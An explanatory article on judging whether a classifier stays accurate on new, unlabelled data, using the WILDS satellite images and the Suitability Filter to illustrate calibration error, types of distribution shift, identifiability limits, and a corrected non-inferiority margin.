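# Quality checks and safety margins when a model's calibration on new, unlabelled data cannot be guaranteed

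## What is calibration, and what is lost when the data change?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" for a tissue slide, or "toxic" or "not toxic" for an online comment. Before a classifier goes into use, its developer runs it on test data with known true labels to measure its accuracy, the share of answers it gets right. In use, the inputs come from later years and other places, and usually nobody supplies true labels, so nobody can measure accuracy this way. Anyone who monitors the model then has to judge from indirect evidence whether its accuracy has held up. When no theorem can guarantee that judgement, two practices from industrial quality control can help: checking small samples and leaving a safety margin.

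### A model that reads satellite images

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets in which training and test data differ in ways that arise in practice. One contains satellite images from five world regions. Each image has one of 62 labels for a building or land use, such as "shopping mall" or "road bridge". The standard task is to train a model on 76,863 images from before 2013 and apply it to later ones.

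The images from before 2013 come from the source distribution, the kind of data on which the developer trained and tested the model, with true labels at hand. Images from 2016 onwards, or from one region only, come from a target distribution, the kind of data the model meets in use. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, trained such a model three times and measured its average accuracy on various subsets, none of them used in training:

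| Images | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, all regions (source) | 3,138 | 62.4% |
| 2014, all regions | 6,192 | 62.4% |
| 2015, all regions | 9,873 | 57.8% |
| 2016, all regions | 15,959 | 55.5% |
| 2017, all regions | 6,149 | 48.6% |
| 2016–17, Africa only | 2,593 | 33.5% |

Tests on the source data did not reveal the problem shown in the last row. The model of Koh and colleagues reached 69.1% accuracy on African images from before 2013, its second-best result among the five regions. To test whether the later images were simply harder, they also trained a second model on a set of the same size, half of it from 2013 or later. In the worst region, this raised accuracy on the later images from 32.3% to 48.6%, so a good part of the loss comes from the change in the data.

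These figures exist only because researchers collected the labels afterwards. Someone using the model in 2017 would have had little more than the images and the model's answers. Labels can be expensive to collect, and Koh and colleagues note that those for satellite images generally need a visit on the ground or an expert's eye. Labels can also come late. In most African countries, at least four years pass between the national surveys that could check a map of household wealth, and a court learns whether a released prisoner reoffends only long after a model has scored the risk. Some outcomes can never be observed, such as how a patient would have fared under the treatment that the doctor did not choose. Where labels come late or never, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues call direct monitoring of a model's performance impossible in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in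 Model Monitoring*.

### Calibration, level by level and on average

The model's confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that most classifiers attach to each answer, is still available. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) writes the condition as P(Ŷ = Y | C = c) = c for every c from 0 to 1, where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true one and C the confidence. To check it, one computes the accuracy among all test items with a confidence of 0.8, then repeats this at other levels. Calibration differs from accuracy. A model that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, though its confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

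*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that unadjusted confidence scores tend to be too high. Developers therefore adjust them using labelled data held back from training. A common adjustment, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by one constant. Pouget and colleagues also train a correctness estimator, a second, small model that outputs the probability that the main model's answer is right. This estimator is a logistic regression on twelve signals computed from the main model's output, including the highest class probability and the gap between the two highest scores. They train it on labelled source data that was not used to train or test the main model.

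Such an estimator can also be right in a much weaker sense, which is on average. Its mean calibration error, δ, is the average estimated probability of being right minus the actual accuracy. A positive δ means the estimator overestimates accuracy, which is the dangerous direction. But δ can be zero even when the estimator is wrong at every level, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

Take 1,000 satellite images in two groups. For 500 of them the estimator gives 0.9, and 400 of the model's answers (80%) are right. For the other 500 it gives 0.5, and 300 answers (60%) are right. The average estimate is 0.7, and 700 of the 1,000 answers are right, so δ = 0. Yet the estimate is ten points too high in one group and ten points too low in the other, and the two errors happen to cancel. The usual yardstick, expected calibration error, does not allow this cancelling. As *How Reliable are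 Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) defines it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bins. Here it comes to 0.1. (The yardstick has a weakness of its own, in that the choice of bins can affect the result.)

Whether the errors cancel depends on the mix of the two groups. Suppose that in a later year 800 of 1,000 images fall into the first group and 200 into the second, with the accuracy inside each group unchanged. The average estimate is now 0.82 and the accuracy 0.76, so δ has risen from zero to +0.06. If the estimator had been calibrated within each group, this change in the mix would have left δ at zero.

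### Reading accuracy off unlabelled data

Calibration matters because it makes it possible to estimate accuracy without labels. If 90% of the answers rated 0.9 are right, 50% of those rated 0.5 are right, and the same holds at every other level, then the sum of the estimated probabilities is the expected number of right answers. If such a model classifies 1,000 unlabelled images with an average estimate of 0.57, about 570 of the classifications should be correct. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proves a version of this for two classes. If the data are split by predicted class and the probabilities are perfectly calibrated within each part, the average probability of being right equals the accuracy. The paper also proves the converse, that a perfect method for predicting accuracy would yield a perfect calibrator, so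 in the two-class case predicting accuracy on new data does not avoid the calibration problem.

Kivimäki and colleagues, in the 2025 reprint of their abstract, report that plain average confidence beat more complicated estimators in many of their experiments with two-class models on synthetic data, although the ranking depended heavily on the case. They also derived confidence intervals for it. All of this requires the model to be calibrated on the target data. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) applies the same averaging to the verdicts of safety classifiers and notes that between refits on labelled data, "calibration is an assumption."

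### Three ways for the data to change

Calibration depends on both the estimator and the data distribution, so an estimator that is calibrated on one distribution may not be calibrated on another. Researchers classify changes in distribution by which part of the distribution stays fixed. In what follows, x is an input and y is its true label.

In **covariate shift**, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between inputs and labels, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, the satellite might begin to deliver more hazy images, but the right label for any given image does not change.

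In **label shift** the class frequencies, P(y), change while the inputs within each class, P(x | y), look as before. Koh and colleagues found far more single residential units and far fewer recreational facilities in the African images than elsewhere, and suspect that this explains part of the fall in accuracy. (The shift is pure only if an African residential unit looks like any other, which is doubtful.)

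In **concept shift**, the right label for the same input changes, so P(y | x) changes. For example, if owners turned shopping malls into warehouses without altering the roofs or car parks, the images would look the same but the old label would be wrong. The related task of mapping wealth may provide a real case. Metal roofs indicate better-off households in Kenya and Uganda, but Koh and colleagues point out that they may indicate poorer ones in other countries.

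Concept shift ruins an estimator because identical images get identical estimates even if their true labels have changed. Kivimäki (2025), in slides on a later estimator that reweights source data to resemble the target, lists concept shift among the conditions under which the method has no guarantee. Label shift harms calibration on ambiguous images. If a patch of grass with a building might be a sports ground or a private house, and sports grounds become rare, the answer "recreational facility" will be right less often at the same confidence.

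Covariate shift can also break calibration, even though every image keeps its label and the model keeps its answer. The estimator uses only a few signals, and images with the same signals can differ in how likely the model is to be right. Suppose that half of the source images rated 0.8 are clear, with 90% of the answers right, and half are hazy, with 70% right. Overall 80% are right, so the estimator is calibrated at this level. If three quarters of the images rated 0.8 are hazy in the target data, only 75% of the answers are right, but the estimate is still 0.8. This is worse than the earlier example with two groups, because here the estimator had passed the strict test at this confidence level on the source data.

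Better training and better adjustment reduce calibration error. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models and compared a range of methods on eight tasks with realistic shifts. Adding a small number of unrelated texture photographs to the data used for the adjustment helped single models but often harmed the calibration of ensembles, which combine several models. Methods that improved calibration under shift also tended to worsen it on the source data. These results don't guarantee calibration on the next target distribution, and no method can guarantee it without assumptions about how source and target differ.

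### The accepted loss, and a test that presumes the worst

Some loss of accuracy is tolerable in most applications, and the margin, m, is the largest drop from source to target that the user accepts. With the 2012 images as the reference and a margin of five percentage points, the satellite model has to reach 57.4% accuracy. The table shows that it passes in 2014, narrowly passes in 2015 and fails from 2016 on.

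In use the accuracy is unknown, and any estimate from a finite sample is subject to chance. Pouget and colleagues therefore use a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than the established one. The test presumes that the model is worse by more than the margin, and only sufficient evidence can overturn that presumption. The result is either "suitable" or "inconclusive", and a model can be rated "inconclusive" because the sample is small or because the model really has become too bad. An ordinary test presumes that there is no difference. With few images it will seldom detect one, and a hasty reader may take this as evidence that the model is still good enough.

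The tester chooses a significance level, commonly 5%, to limit the rate of false clearance. At that level, if accuracy has dropped by more than the margin, the test should declare the model suitable at most 5% of the time. But because the target data have no labels, the test compares average estimated probabilities, and the limit applies to accuracy only if these averages are correct. Suppose accuracy has fallen from 62% on the source to 53% on the target, while the estimator, which is accurate on the source, gives an average of 58% on the target. The drop then appears to be four points, so a test with a five-point margin will clear the model, and a larger sample makes this mistake more certain.

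Prediction sets, another way to express uncertainty, have the same problem. A prediction set is a set of candidate labels, such as "shopping mall or parking lot", meant to contain the true label with a stated probability, called its coverage. The standard method, conformal prediction, uses labelled source data to find the score that, say, 90% of the true labels reach. The set for a new image then includes every label that reaches that score. For new images from the same distribution, coverage is at least 90% on average, but this is not guaranteed for each class or region separately, and the sets may be long. Under a shift, the true labels may score lower than before, and coverage can then fall below 90% without any visible sign.

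For the test with a margin, Pouget and colleagues propose measuring the missing quantity periodically. The model's owner has people label a small sample of target data, then compares the average estimated probability with the share of answers that are right. This labelled target check gives an estimate of δ on the target, and the test data give one for the source. The owner then tightens the margin by the amount of overestimation on the target beyond that on the source, which gives the corrected margin, m'. In the last example, the estimator was five points too high, which uses up the whole five-point margin. The average estimate on the target would now have to be at least the 62% measured on the source, so at 58% the model no longer passes. The owner relies on this correction in place of a guarantee that calibration carries over to the target, and its accuracy depends on how well the labelled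 sample represents the data that follow.

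## Why can unlabelled data not show that calibration still holds?

A label-free check, such as the correctness estimator's average, is computed from target inputs and model outputs alone. The estimator's calibration also depends on the true labels. Two target distributions can therefore have the same inputs and model outputs even though the estimator is calibrated on one and badly wrong on the other.

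### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a model is right on 90% of its source data and its correctness estimator is calibrated there. On the target data, the estimator gives every answer a 0.9 chance of being right. In a stable world, 90% of those answers are right. In a changed world, only 50% are right, because many buildings have changed use but look the same. The labelled source data, the target images, the model's answers and the estimates are the same in both worlds, but δ is zero in the stable world and +0.4 in the changed one.

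With a margin of five percentage points, the model is suitable in the stable world and far from suitable in the changed one. A label-free test receives the same data in both, so it must return "suitable" equally often in both. If it clears the model 80% of the time in the stable world, it also does so 80% of the time in the changed world, where every clearance is false. If false clearances are limited to 5%, the test can clear the model at most 5% of the time in the stable world too, which is no better than clearing it at random 5% of the time.

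More unlabelled images don't help. The target accuracy of a model f is the sum over all inputs x of p_t(x) · p_t(f(x) | x), where p_t(x) is the share of input x in the target data and p_t(f(x) | x) is the probability that the model's answer to x is the true label. A million unlabelled images determine the first factor very precisely but contain no information about the second. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that even exact knowledge of the observable distributions leaves more than one possible value for the target accuracy. Unlike sampling error, this problem does not shrink as the sample grows. Labels give direct information about the second factor. Of 20 randomly chosen target images with true labels, one expects 18 right answers in the stable world and 10 in the changed one, and the rule "stable if at least 15 are right" is correct about 98% of the time or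 more.

### When is accuracy identifiable?

Pouget and colleagues rely on *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) for the claim that calibration on the target cannot be achieved without assumptions about the shift. That paper studies a related problem, learning a good classifier for the target from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. It considers three assumptions: that the source and target inputs are similarly distributed, that some classifier of the permitted kind has a low error on both, and that the shift is a pure covariate shift. If either of the first two is dropped, no learning algorithm without target labels is guaranteed to succeed under the remaining two.

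In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) asked a similar question about estimating accuracy. Their Proposition 1 shows that even a tester who knows the labelled source distribution and the target input distribution perfectly can identify an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible target label rule, p_t(y | x).

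One direction of the proof is immediate, since anyone who knows the label rule can compute the accuracy. For the other direction, take two classes, 0 and 1, and two label rules that are both compatible with the data but differ on some inputs. Choose a classifier that answers 0 wherever class 1 is more likely under rule one than under rule two, and 1 wherever class 1 is less likely. The classifier does worse under rule one on all those inputs, so its accuracy depends on which rule is true, and nobody can tell from the data which one is. The proof chooses this classifier to suit the two rules. Another classifier might happen to have the same accuracy under both, but a method meant for any classifier cannot rely on that.

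It follows (their Corollary 1) that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. This is already so when the tester knows that the shift is either a covariate shift or a label shift and doesn't know which. Take a model that separates sports grounds from private houses, with "sports ground" as its answer for every grassy image and "house" for every other:

| 1,000 images | Grassy | Not grassy | Right answers |
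|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 600 (500 sports grounds, 100 houses) | 400 (all houses) | 900 |
| Target, if covariate shift | 280 (233 sports grounds, 47 houses) | 720 (all houses) | 953 |
| Target, if label shift | 280 (100 sports grounds, 180 houses) | 720 (all houses) | 820 |

Without labels, the tester learns only that the share of grassy images has fallen from 60% to 28%. If this is covariate shift, five in six grassy images are still sports grounds, and accuracy has risen to 95%. If it is label shift, one house in five still looks grassy, but houses now make up 90% of the images, and accuracy has fallen to 82%. With a five-point margin, the model passes under covariate shift and fails under label shift.

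Garg and colleagues make the point with two overlapping bell curves instead of grass and houses. They claim that the two error rates differ for every classifier, but the rates are equal when the source classes are equally frequent and the boundary is halfway between the curves. The corollary still holds because it needs only one classifier for which the rates differ.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule an assumption out. If only 10% of the target images were grassy, pure label shift would be impossible here, since even a target of only houses would be 20% grassy. But data can fit an assumption without confirming it, as with the 28%.

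### The price of covering both worlds

A cautious user might stop estimating accuracy and ask instead for prediction sets that are safe whatever the new data are like. A set of all 62 land-use labels, for example, always contains the true one. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, work out what must be given up for this safety when coverage has to hold for each class separately.

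Their Proposition 2 compares two target distributions with identical inputs. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 target images have a look that the model hardly associates with warehouses, and that another 50 show warehouses that look as expected. In the first distribution, all 200 odd-looking images also show warehouses. To cover 90% of the 250 warehouses, the rule has to include "warehouse" in the sets of at least 225, and so of at least 175 odd-looking images. In the second distribution, none of the 200 is a warehouse. The rule receives the same images and returns the same sets, so at least 175 sets contain a label that does not improve coverage, and the average set is at least 0.175 labels larger than necessary. In general, the excess is at least m(θ − α)/θ, where m is the share of odd-looking images (here 0.2), θ is the share of the class that they make up in the distribution where they belong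 to it (0.8), and α is the permitted rate of misses (0.1). The same bound applies to rules that add labels at random.

The proposition assumes that the target label rule can be anything. Han and colleagues stress that label-free guarantees are still possible under covariate shift, label shift or any other assumption that ties the target to the source, because each of these excludes some target label rules before anyone collects a label. Three such assumptions matter for the correctness estimator.

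### Reweighting the source under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the labelled source data contain all the label information needed, but in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by giving each source item the weight w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x), the frequency of such inputs in the target divided by their frequency in the source. The weighted share of right answers on the source then equals the accuracy on the target. In the table, a grassy image gets the weight 0.28/0.60 ≈ 0.47 and any other image 0.72/0.40 = 1.8. The source has 500 right answers on grassy images and 400 on the rest, and 500 × (0.28/0.60) + 400 × 1.8 gives the 953 of the covariate-shift row. One can recalibrate an estimator with the same weights.

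Weighting works only if every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source. If a new satellite delivers infrared images and the source has none, no weight can make up for the missing labels. Inputs that are rare in the source cause a milder problem. If a kind of image makes up 0.1% of the source and 10% of the target, each such image gets a weight of 100, so three of 3,000 labelled source images would carry a tenth of the total weight in the estimate.

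The weights are hard to obtain. Grassy images are easy to count, but no two real satellite images are alike, so the tester has to estimate the ratio from samples. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show for the learning problem that the required sample size grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about source and target. Most of that sample can be unlabelled target data, so more unlabelled data does help here, unlike in the two-worlds example.

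Weighting on the model's confidence alone may not avoid the difficulty. According to Garg and colleagues, a summary of the input is enough only if the label depends on nothing else in the input once the summary is known, and confidence may not meet this condition. For example, hazy images may become more common among those rated 0.8 while the number of images at each confidence level stays the same. All the weights are then 1, and the estimate remains too high.

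Reweighting is also risky for someone unsure whether the assumption holds. Ben David and colleagues construct pairs of learning tasks that look the same on the available data, yet reweighting clearly improves results on one task and severely worsens them on the other.

### Correcting the class frequencies under label shift

Under label shift, only the target's class frequencies are missing, instead of a ratio for every possible image. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) estimates them from the model's answers on the target and its confusion matrix, which records how often the model gives each answer for each true class on labelled source data. In the example, the model answers "sports ground" for all sports grounds and for 20% of houses, and 28% of its answers on the target are "sports ground". If q is the unknown share of sports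 grounds in the target, then q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.28, so q = 0.1. With more classes, this becomes a system of linear equations, one for each class.

Dividing the new frequencies by the old gives a weight for each class: 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for sports grounds and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for houses. These weights also repair calibration. On the source, the answer "sports ground" was right in five cases out of six. Sports grounds given that answer made up 50% of the source, so with a weight of 0.2 they make up 10% of the target. The model gives that answer for 28% of the target, so it is now right in 10 cases out of 28, or 36%. In *LaSCal*, Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024) apply this calculation at each level of the model's scores to estimate the calibration error on the target, then choose the temperature that minimises it. Their method matched or beat the alternatives they tried. For the wildlife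 photographs and product reviews, however, they created the shift themselves by removing examples of some classes from an ordinary test set, which guaranteed that the assumption held.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the class frequencies can be estimated correctly even if the model is inaccurate or uncalibrated, but its confusion matrix must be invertible. If the model answered "sports ground" for half of each class, that answer would make up half of the target whatever q is. If the model gave that answer for 52% of sports grounds and 48% of houses, the equations would have a solution, but it would be of little use because an error of one percentage point in the share of "sports ground" answers would change the estimate of q by 25 points, compared with 1.25 points in the example above. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) describes this amplification of small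 errors as the method's main limitation. A class that is new in the target, such as solar farms, has no column in the matrix.

Prediction sets allow a simpler remedy that doesn't require estimating class frequencies. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that setting a separate threshold for each class preserves coverage however the frequencies change, though it makes the sets larger. The guarantee holds only if the shift is a pure label shift. Han and colleagues tested class-wise source thresholds on several real shifts, aiming for 90% coverage. For a model that recognises human actions on video, these thresholds raised the average coverage of the weakest tenth of classes from 82.6% to 89.7% after a change of camera angle. When the recordings came from a different dataset and sensor, overall coverage was about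 50% with or without them. For a model moved from sketches to real images, average coverage of the weakest tenth fell from 86.9% to 78.0%, while the average set grew from 4.9 labels to 13.9. A user could not have predicted from the source thresholds alone which of these results to expect.

### Multicalibration when the target is part of the source

Both corrections so far need unlabelled data from the target, whereas multicalibration is applied beforehand. It requires the estimator to be calibrated within each of many possibly overlapping groups, as well as on the source as a whole. A typical algorithm searches for a group and a confidence level at which the average estimate differs from the accuracy, corrects the estimates there, and repeats until it finds no sizeable difference. Pouget and colleagues suggest multicalibration when the possible targets are subpopulations of the source. Their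 example is credit scoring, where a lender might apply a model mainly to people with short credit histories, who are rare in the training data.

The reason it works fits in one line. Let p(x) be the estimated probability that the model's answer is right, and let c be 1 if it is right and 0 if not. Under covariate shift, the mean calibration error on the target is

δ = E_target[p(x) − c] = E_source[w(x)(p(x) − c)],

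with the same weights w as before. Multicalibration brings the average of h(x)(p(x) − c) on the source close to zero for every function h on a chosen list. If w is on the list, δ is close to zero on the target as well, though nobody knew the target when calibrating. For a subpopulation, w is simply a constant inside the group and zero outside it. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) recounts the general form of this result, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends it to lists that contain only a good approximation of w.

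The protection covers only the groups on the list, and each group must have enough labelled source items to measure its errors. A group may also change after calibration. One could calibrate separately on the African images in the satellite source data, but they date from before accuracy there collapsed. African images from 2016–17 are not a subpopulation of that source, even though they share the group's name.

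### Estimates that work without a guarantee

These results rule out a label-free method that is right in every possible world, but they do not imply that label-free estimates are usually wrong, and the shifts that occur in practice may be easier to handle than the worst case. Garg and colleagues propose a simple estimate. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source items above it equals the model's accuracy on the source, then use the share of target items above the same threshold as the estimated accuracy. For the satellite images, this estimate was off by 2.7 percentage points on average, while plain average confidence, after temperature scaling, was off by 12.8. The improvement is large, but 2.7 points is still more than half of a five-point margin. On tests where the target contained kinds of objects missing from the training data (such as new breeds of dog under the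 label "dog"), the average error of the better variant ranged from about 7 to 18 points. In the two-worlds example, the method would return the same number in both worlds.

How much unlabelled data helps depends on what one already knows. In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) illustrate this with points in a plane and a learner who knows that either the horizontal or the vertical position reliably predicts the label in both source and target. If one position fails on the source, the source labels show that the learner should use the other. If both work on the source, but the target points lie far from all source points when measured by one of them, unlabelled target data can rule that one out. If both fit the available data equally well but imply conflicting labels for the target, the learner needs a few labelled target points to choose between them, however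 much unlabelled data is available.

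## How does the corrected margin work, and has it been tested?

The suitability filter of Pouget and colleagues combines a label-free test with a correction that requires a few target labels. The algebra behind the correction is simple and holds for errors of any size, but the main experiments did not use the correction.

### From raw scores to a verdict

The filter involves a model owner with labelled source data and a user with unlabelled data from the target distribution. The owner splits the source data into three parts: one to train the main model, one to fit the correctness estimator, and a test set that serves as the reference.

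For each image, the main model computes one raw score per class, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The filter derives twelve signals from the scores and probabilities. Five describe the probabilities: the highest one, their standard deviation, their entropy (which is high when the probability is spread over many classes), the ratio of the top two, and the sum of the top tenth. Five more describe the raw scores in similar ways. The last two are losses, or penalties for a wrong answer, computed as if the model's own answer were the true label. Several signals carry the same information in different forms. For example, the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the highest probability. Because all twelve signals come from the scores, haze or an unfamiliar style of building can affect the estimate only if it changes the scores.

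The correctness estimator turns the signals into a probability:

p(x) = σ(w · s(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here s(x) is the list of twelve signals, w a list of twelve weights and b a constant. A weighted sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. The owner marks each image in the second part of the source data with 1 if the main model classified it correctly and 0 if not, then chooses the w and b whose estimates best fit these marks. Pouget and colleagues tried more flexible estimators and found no consistent improvement.

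Fitting the constant b in a standard logistic regression makes the average estimate on the fitting data equal to the share of right answers there, so δ is exactly zero on those data. On fresh source data, δ should be close to zero, apart from chance, but the procedure does not constrain δ on the target.

The owner next applies the estimator to the test data and to the user data, and compares the two averages with a one-sided Welch test, a version of the t-test that allows the two samples to have different spreads. It computes

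t = (average on user data − average on test data + m) / SE, with SE = √(s²_user/n_user + s²_test/n_test),

where s is the standard deviation of the individual estimates and n the number of images. SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the difference between the averages. With large samples and a significance level of 5%, the filter returns SUITABLE if t exceeds about 1.64 and INCONCLUSIVE otherwise.

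Suppose 3,000 test images have an average estimate of 0.62 and 1,000 user images have an average of 0.60, both with a standard deviation of 0.25. SE is then about 0.009. With a margin of 0.05, t = 0.03/0.009 ≈ 3.3, and the result is SUITABLE. With only 100 user images and the same averages, SE rises to 0.025 and t falls to 1.2, so the result is INCONCLUSIVE.

The test's 5% limit on wrong clearances assumes independent, normally distributed samples. Probabilities between 0 and 1 cannot follow a normal distribution, but the average of a thousand of them nearly does, so violating this assumption has little effect. A lack of independence can matter more, because a thousand images of the same fifty sites contain less information than a thousand images of different sites, and the formula would then give too small an SE.

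Even then, the 5% limit applies to the true averages μ_source and μ_target, which are the values the estimator would give with unlimited data from each distribution. Each of these averages differs from the accuracy by its δ.

### Moving the error into the margin

Let A stand for accuracy. Since δ is the average estimate minus the accuracy,

μ_source = A_source + δ_source and μ_target = A_target + δ_target.

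The model is unsuitable if A_target < A_source − m. Replacing each A by μ − δ gives

μ_target − δ_target < μ_source − δ_source − m,

and moving both errors to the right-hand side gives

μ_target < μ_source − m′, with m′ = m + δ_source − δ_target.

Checking the average estimates against m′ is therefore the same as checking the accuracies against m. If the owner knows both errors and runs the Welch test with m′, the test's 5% limit applies to false clearance.

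In the example above, suppose that δ_source is 0 and δ_target is 0.04. The margin shrinks from m = 0.05 to m′ = 0.01, and t changes from 3.3 to −1.1. The estimated drop, from 0.62 to 0.60, is within m but not within m′, so the model fails the corrected test. This is the correct result, because the model's true accuracy on the target is 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56, a drop of six points. If 0.62 and 0.60 are the true averages, then across many fresh samples of the same size, the uncorrected test clears this unsuitable model about 95% of the time, and the corrected test clears it about 0.3% of the time.

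The next table varies δ_target and keeps everything else fixed (m = 0.05, δ_source = 0, source accuracy 0.62). It leaves out the allowance for chance.

| δ_target | m′ | Lowest average estimate that passes | True accuracy at that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

The last column stays the same because the user's tolerance has not changed. In the first row, the estimator underestimates accuracy on the target, so the correction loosens the margin. An owner who distrusts a small labelled sample could apply the correction only when it tightens the margin, but this would produce more inconclusive results.

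In the last row the margin is negative, which happens whenever the overestimation on the target exceeds that on the source by more than m. The model then passes only if its average estimate is higher on the target than on the source, here by three points. The estimate has to be higher because an estimator that is eight points too high gives 0.65 for a model whose accuracy is 0.57. In the changed world of the previous section, δ_target was 0.4, so m′ would be −0.35 and the average estimate would have to reach 1.25. That is impossible, so the model rightly never passes.

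Pouget and colleagues state their guarantee for "δ-calibrated" estimators, whose δ is much smaller than 1, and say that no guarantee is possible without this condition. But every estimator has some δ on any distribution, because the estimator has an average estimate there and the main model has an accuracy. The derivation above works for a δ of any size, but the owner does not know δ_target.

Unlabelled data supply μ_target, so anyone who also knew δ_target could subtract it from μ_target to get the accuracy. The correction is useful only if δ_target stays stable for a while after someone measures it. Suppose a labelled check in March finds δ_target = 0.04. By June, haze has lowered the model's accuracy by another five points, and because haze also flattens the model's scores, the average estimate falls by five points too. The error is still 0.04, and the filter detects the loss without any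 new labels. If accuracy instead falls five points because owners have turned malls into warehouses, the estimates do not change. The error is then 0.09, and the correction from March is five points too small.

### Measuring the two errors

On the test data, and again on the small sample from the labelled target check, the owner computes

Δ = (1/N) Σ [p(x_i) − c_i],

where N is the number of labelled items, and c_i is 1 if the model's answer to item i is right and 0 if it is wrong. Δ is thus the measured counterpart of δ, and the corrected margin becomes m′ = m + Δ_test − Δ_user.

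A diagram by Pouget and colleagues shows a case in which both errors are positive. On the test data, the accuracy is 80% and the estimate is 85%. On the user data, the accuracy is 60% and the estimate is 72%. The estimated drop is therefore 13 points, while the true drop is 20. The correction subtracts the difference between the two errors, 12 − 5 = 7 points, from the margin. With an unusually generous margin of 15 points, the model would pass the uncorrected comparison, since 13 is less than 15. The corrected margin is 8 points, so the model fails.

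On the source side, the correction removes the estimator, because the average estimate on the test data minus Δ_test equals the measured accuracy there. Apart from the allowance for chance, the corrected rule therefore requires the average estimate on the user data, minus Δ_user, to be at least the measured test accuracy minus m. If the owner labelled all the user data, the estimator would disappear from that side too, and the rule would compare two measured accuracies. With a small labelled sample, Δ_user has its own sampling error. The test's 5% limit ignores this error because the formula treats m′ as known.

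### A sign that points the wrong way

The 2025 preprint by Pouget and colleagues uses two opposite signs for δ, so anyone who implements its correction has to check which one applies. In Definition 4.1, the share of right answers among those with an estimated probability ν is ν + ε(ν), and δ is the average of ε. This makes δ accuracy minus average estimate, which is negative when the estimator is too optimistic. Lemma 4.3 and Equation 11, the formula for Δ above, use the reverse order, average estimate minus accuracy. The proof in the appendix switches from one sign to the other midway, where a drafting note, "(CHANGE THIS)", is still in the text.

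The formula for m′ is correct under the lemma's sign convention, but under the definition's it moves the margin in the wrong direction. For example, an estimator that is four points too high on the target would have δ_target = −0.04 under the definition, and the margin of 0.05 would grow to 0.09 when it should shrink to 0.01. The model would then pass with an average estimate of 0.53 and a true accuracy of 0.49, thirteen points below the source. The mistake is easy to make and hard to notice, since a margin of 0.09 looks as reasonable as one of 0.01. A quick check is to enter a case where the estimator is too optimistic and see whether the margin shrinks.

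The slip does not affect the reasoning behind the method. Nor does it affect the main experiments, because they did not use the correction.

### The experiments on three datasets

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on three of the WILDS datasets: the satellite images, online comments that a model sorts into toxic and non-toxic, and RxRx1, which contains microscope images of cells from different laboratory batches. They divided the data into folds, and in each run one fold served as the user data, with its labels hidden from the filter. They split the remaining source data into 15 parts and used one part to fit the correctness estimator and another as test data, which gives 15 × 14 = 210 runs per fold. They then used the hidden labels to check whether each verdict was right.

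The margin in these runs was zero, so a model counted as suitable only if it was at least as accurate on the user data as on the test data. The significance level was 5%. The results are averages over three models with different random starting points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| User data | Correct verdicts | Unsuitable cases cleared | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, source folds | 81.8% ± 3.1 | 2.7% ± 3.3 | 0.969 |
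| Satellite images, shifted folds | 91.9% ± 2.5 | 1.8% ± 1.7 | 0.965 |
| Cell images, source folds | 100% | 0% | 1.000 |
| Cell images, shifted folds | 97.5% ± 7.2 | 3.1% ± 8.8 | 0.997 |
| Comments, source folds | 93.3% ± 5.3 | 0.2% ± 0.7 | 0.997 |

The share of correct verdicts depends heavily on the mix of cases. Among the shifted satellite folds, unsuitable cases were nearly three times as common as suitable ones, so a filter that always returned INCONCLUSIVE would have been right almost 75% of the time. This makes the actual result of 91.9% less striking. Together with the rate of false clearance, it implies that the filter recognised a little under three quarters of the suitable cases. The cell images were easy for a different reason. Pouget and colleagues point out that the model's accuracy differed so much from fold to fold that a rough estimate of it was enough.

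The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen suitable case produces stronger evidence of suitability than a randomly chosen unsuitable one. Values around 0.97 mean that the filter ranks cases very well, but they are weak evidence of calibration on the target. If the estimator were five points too high on all user data, the ranking would hardly change, but many verdicts would be wrong.

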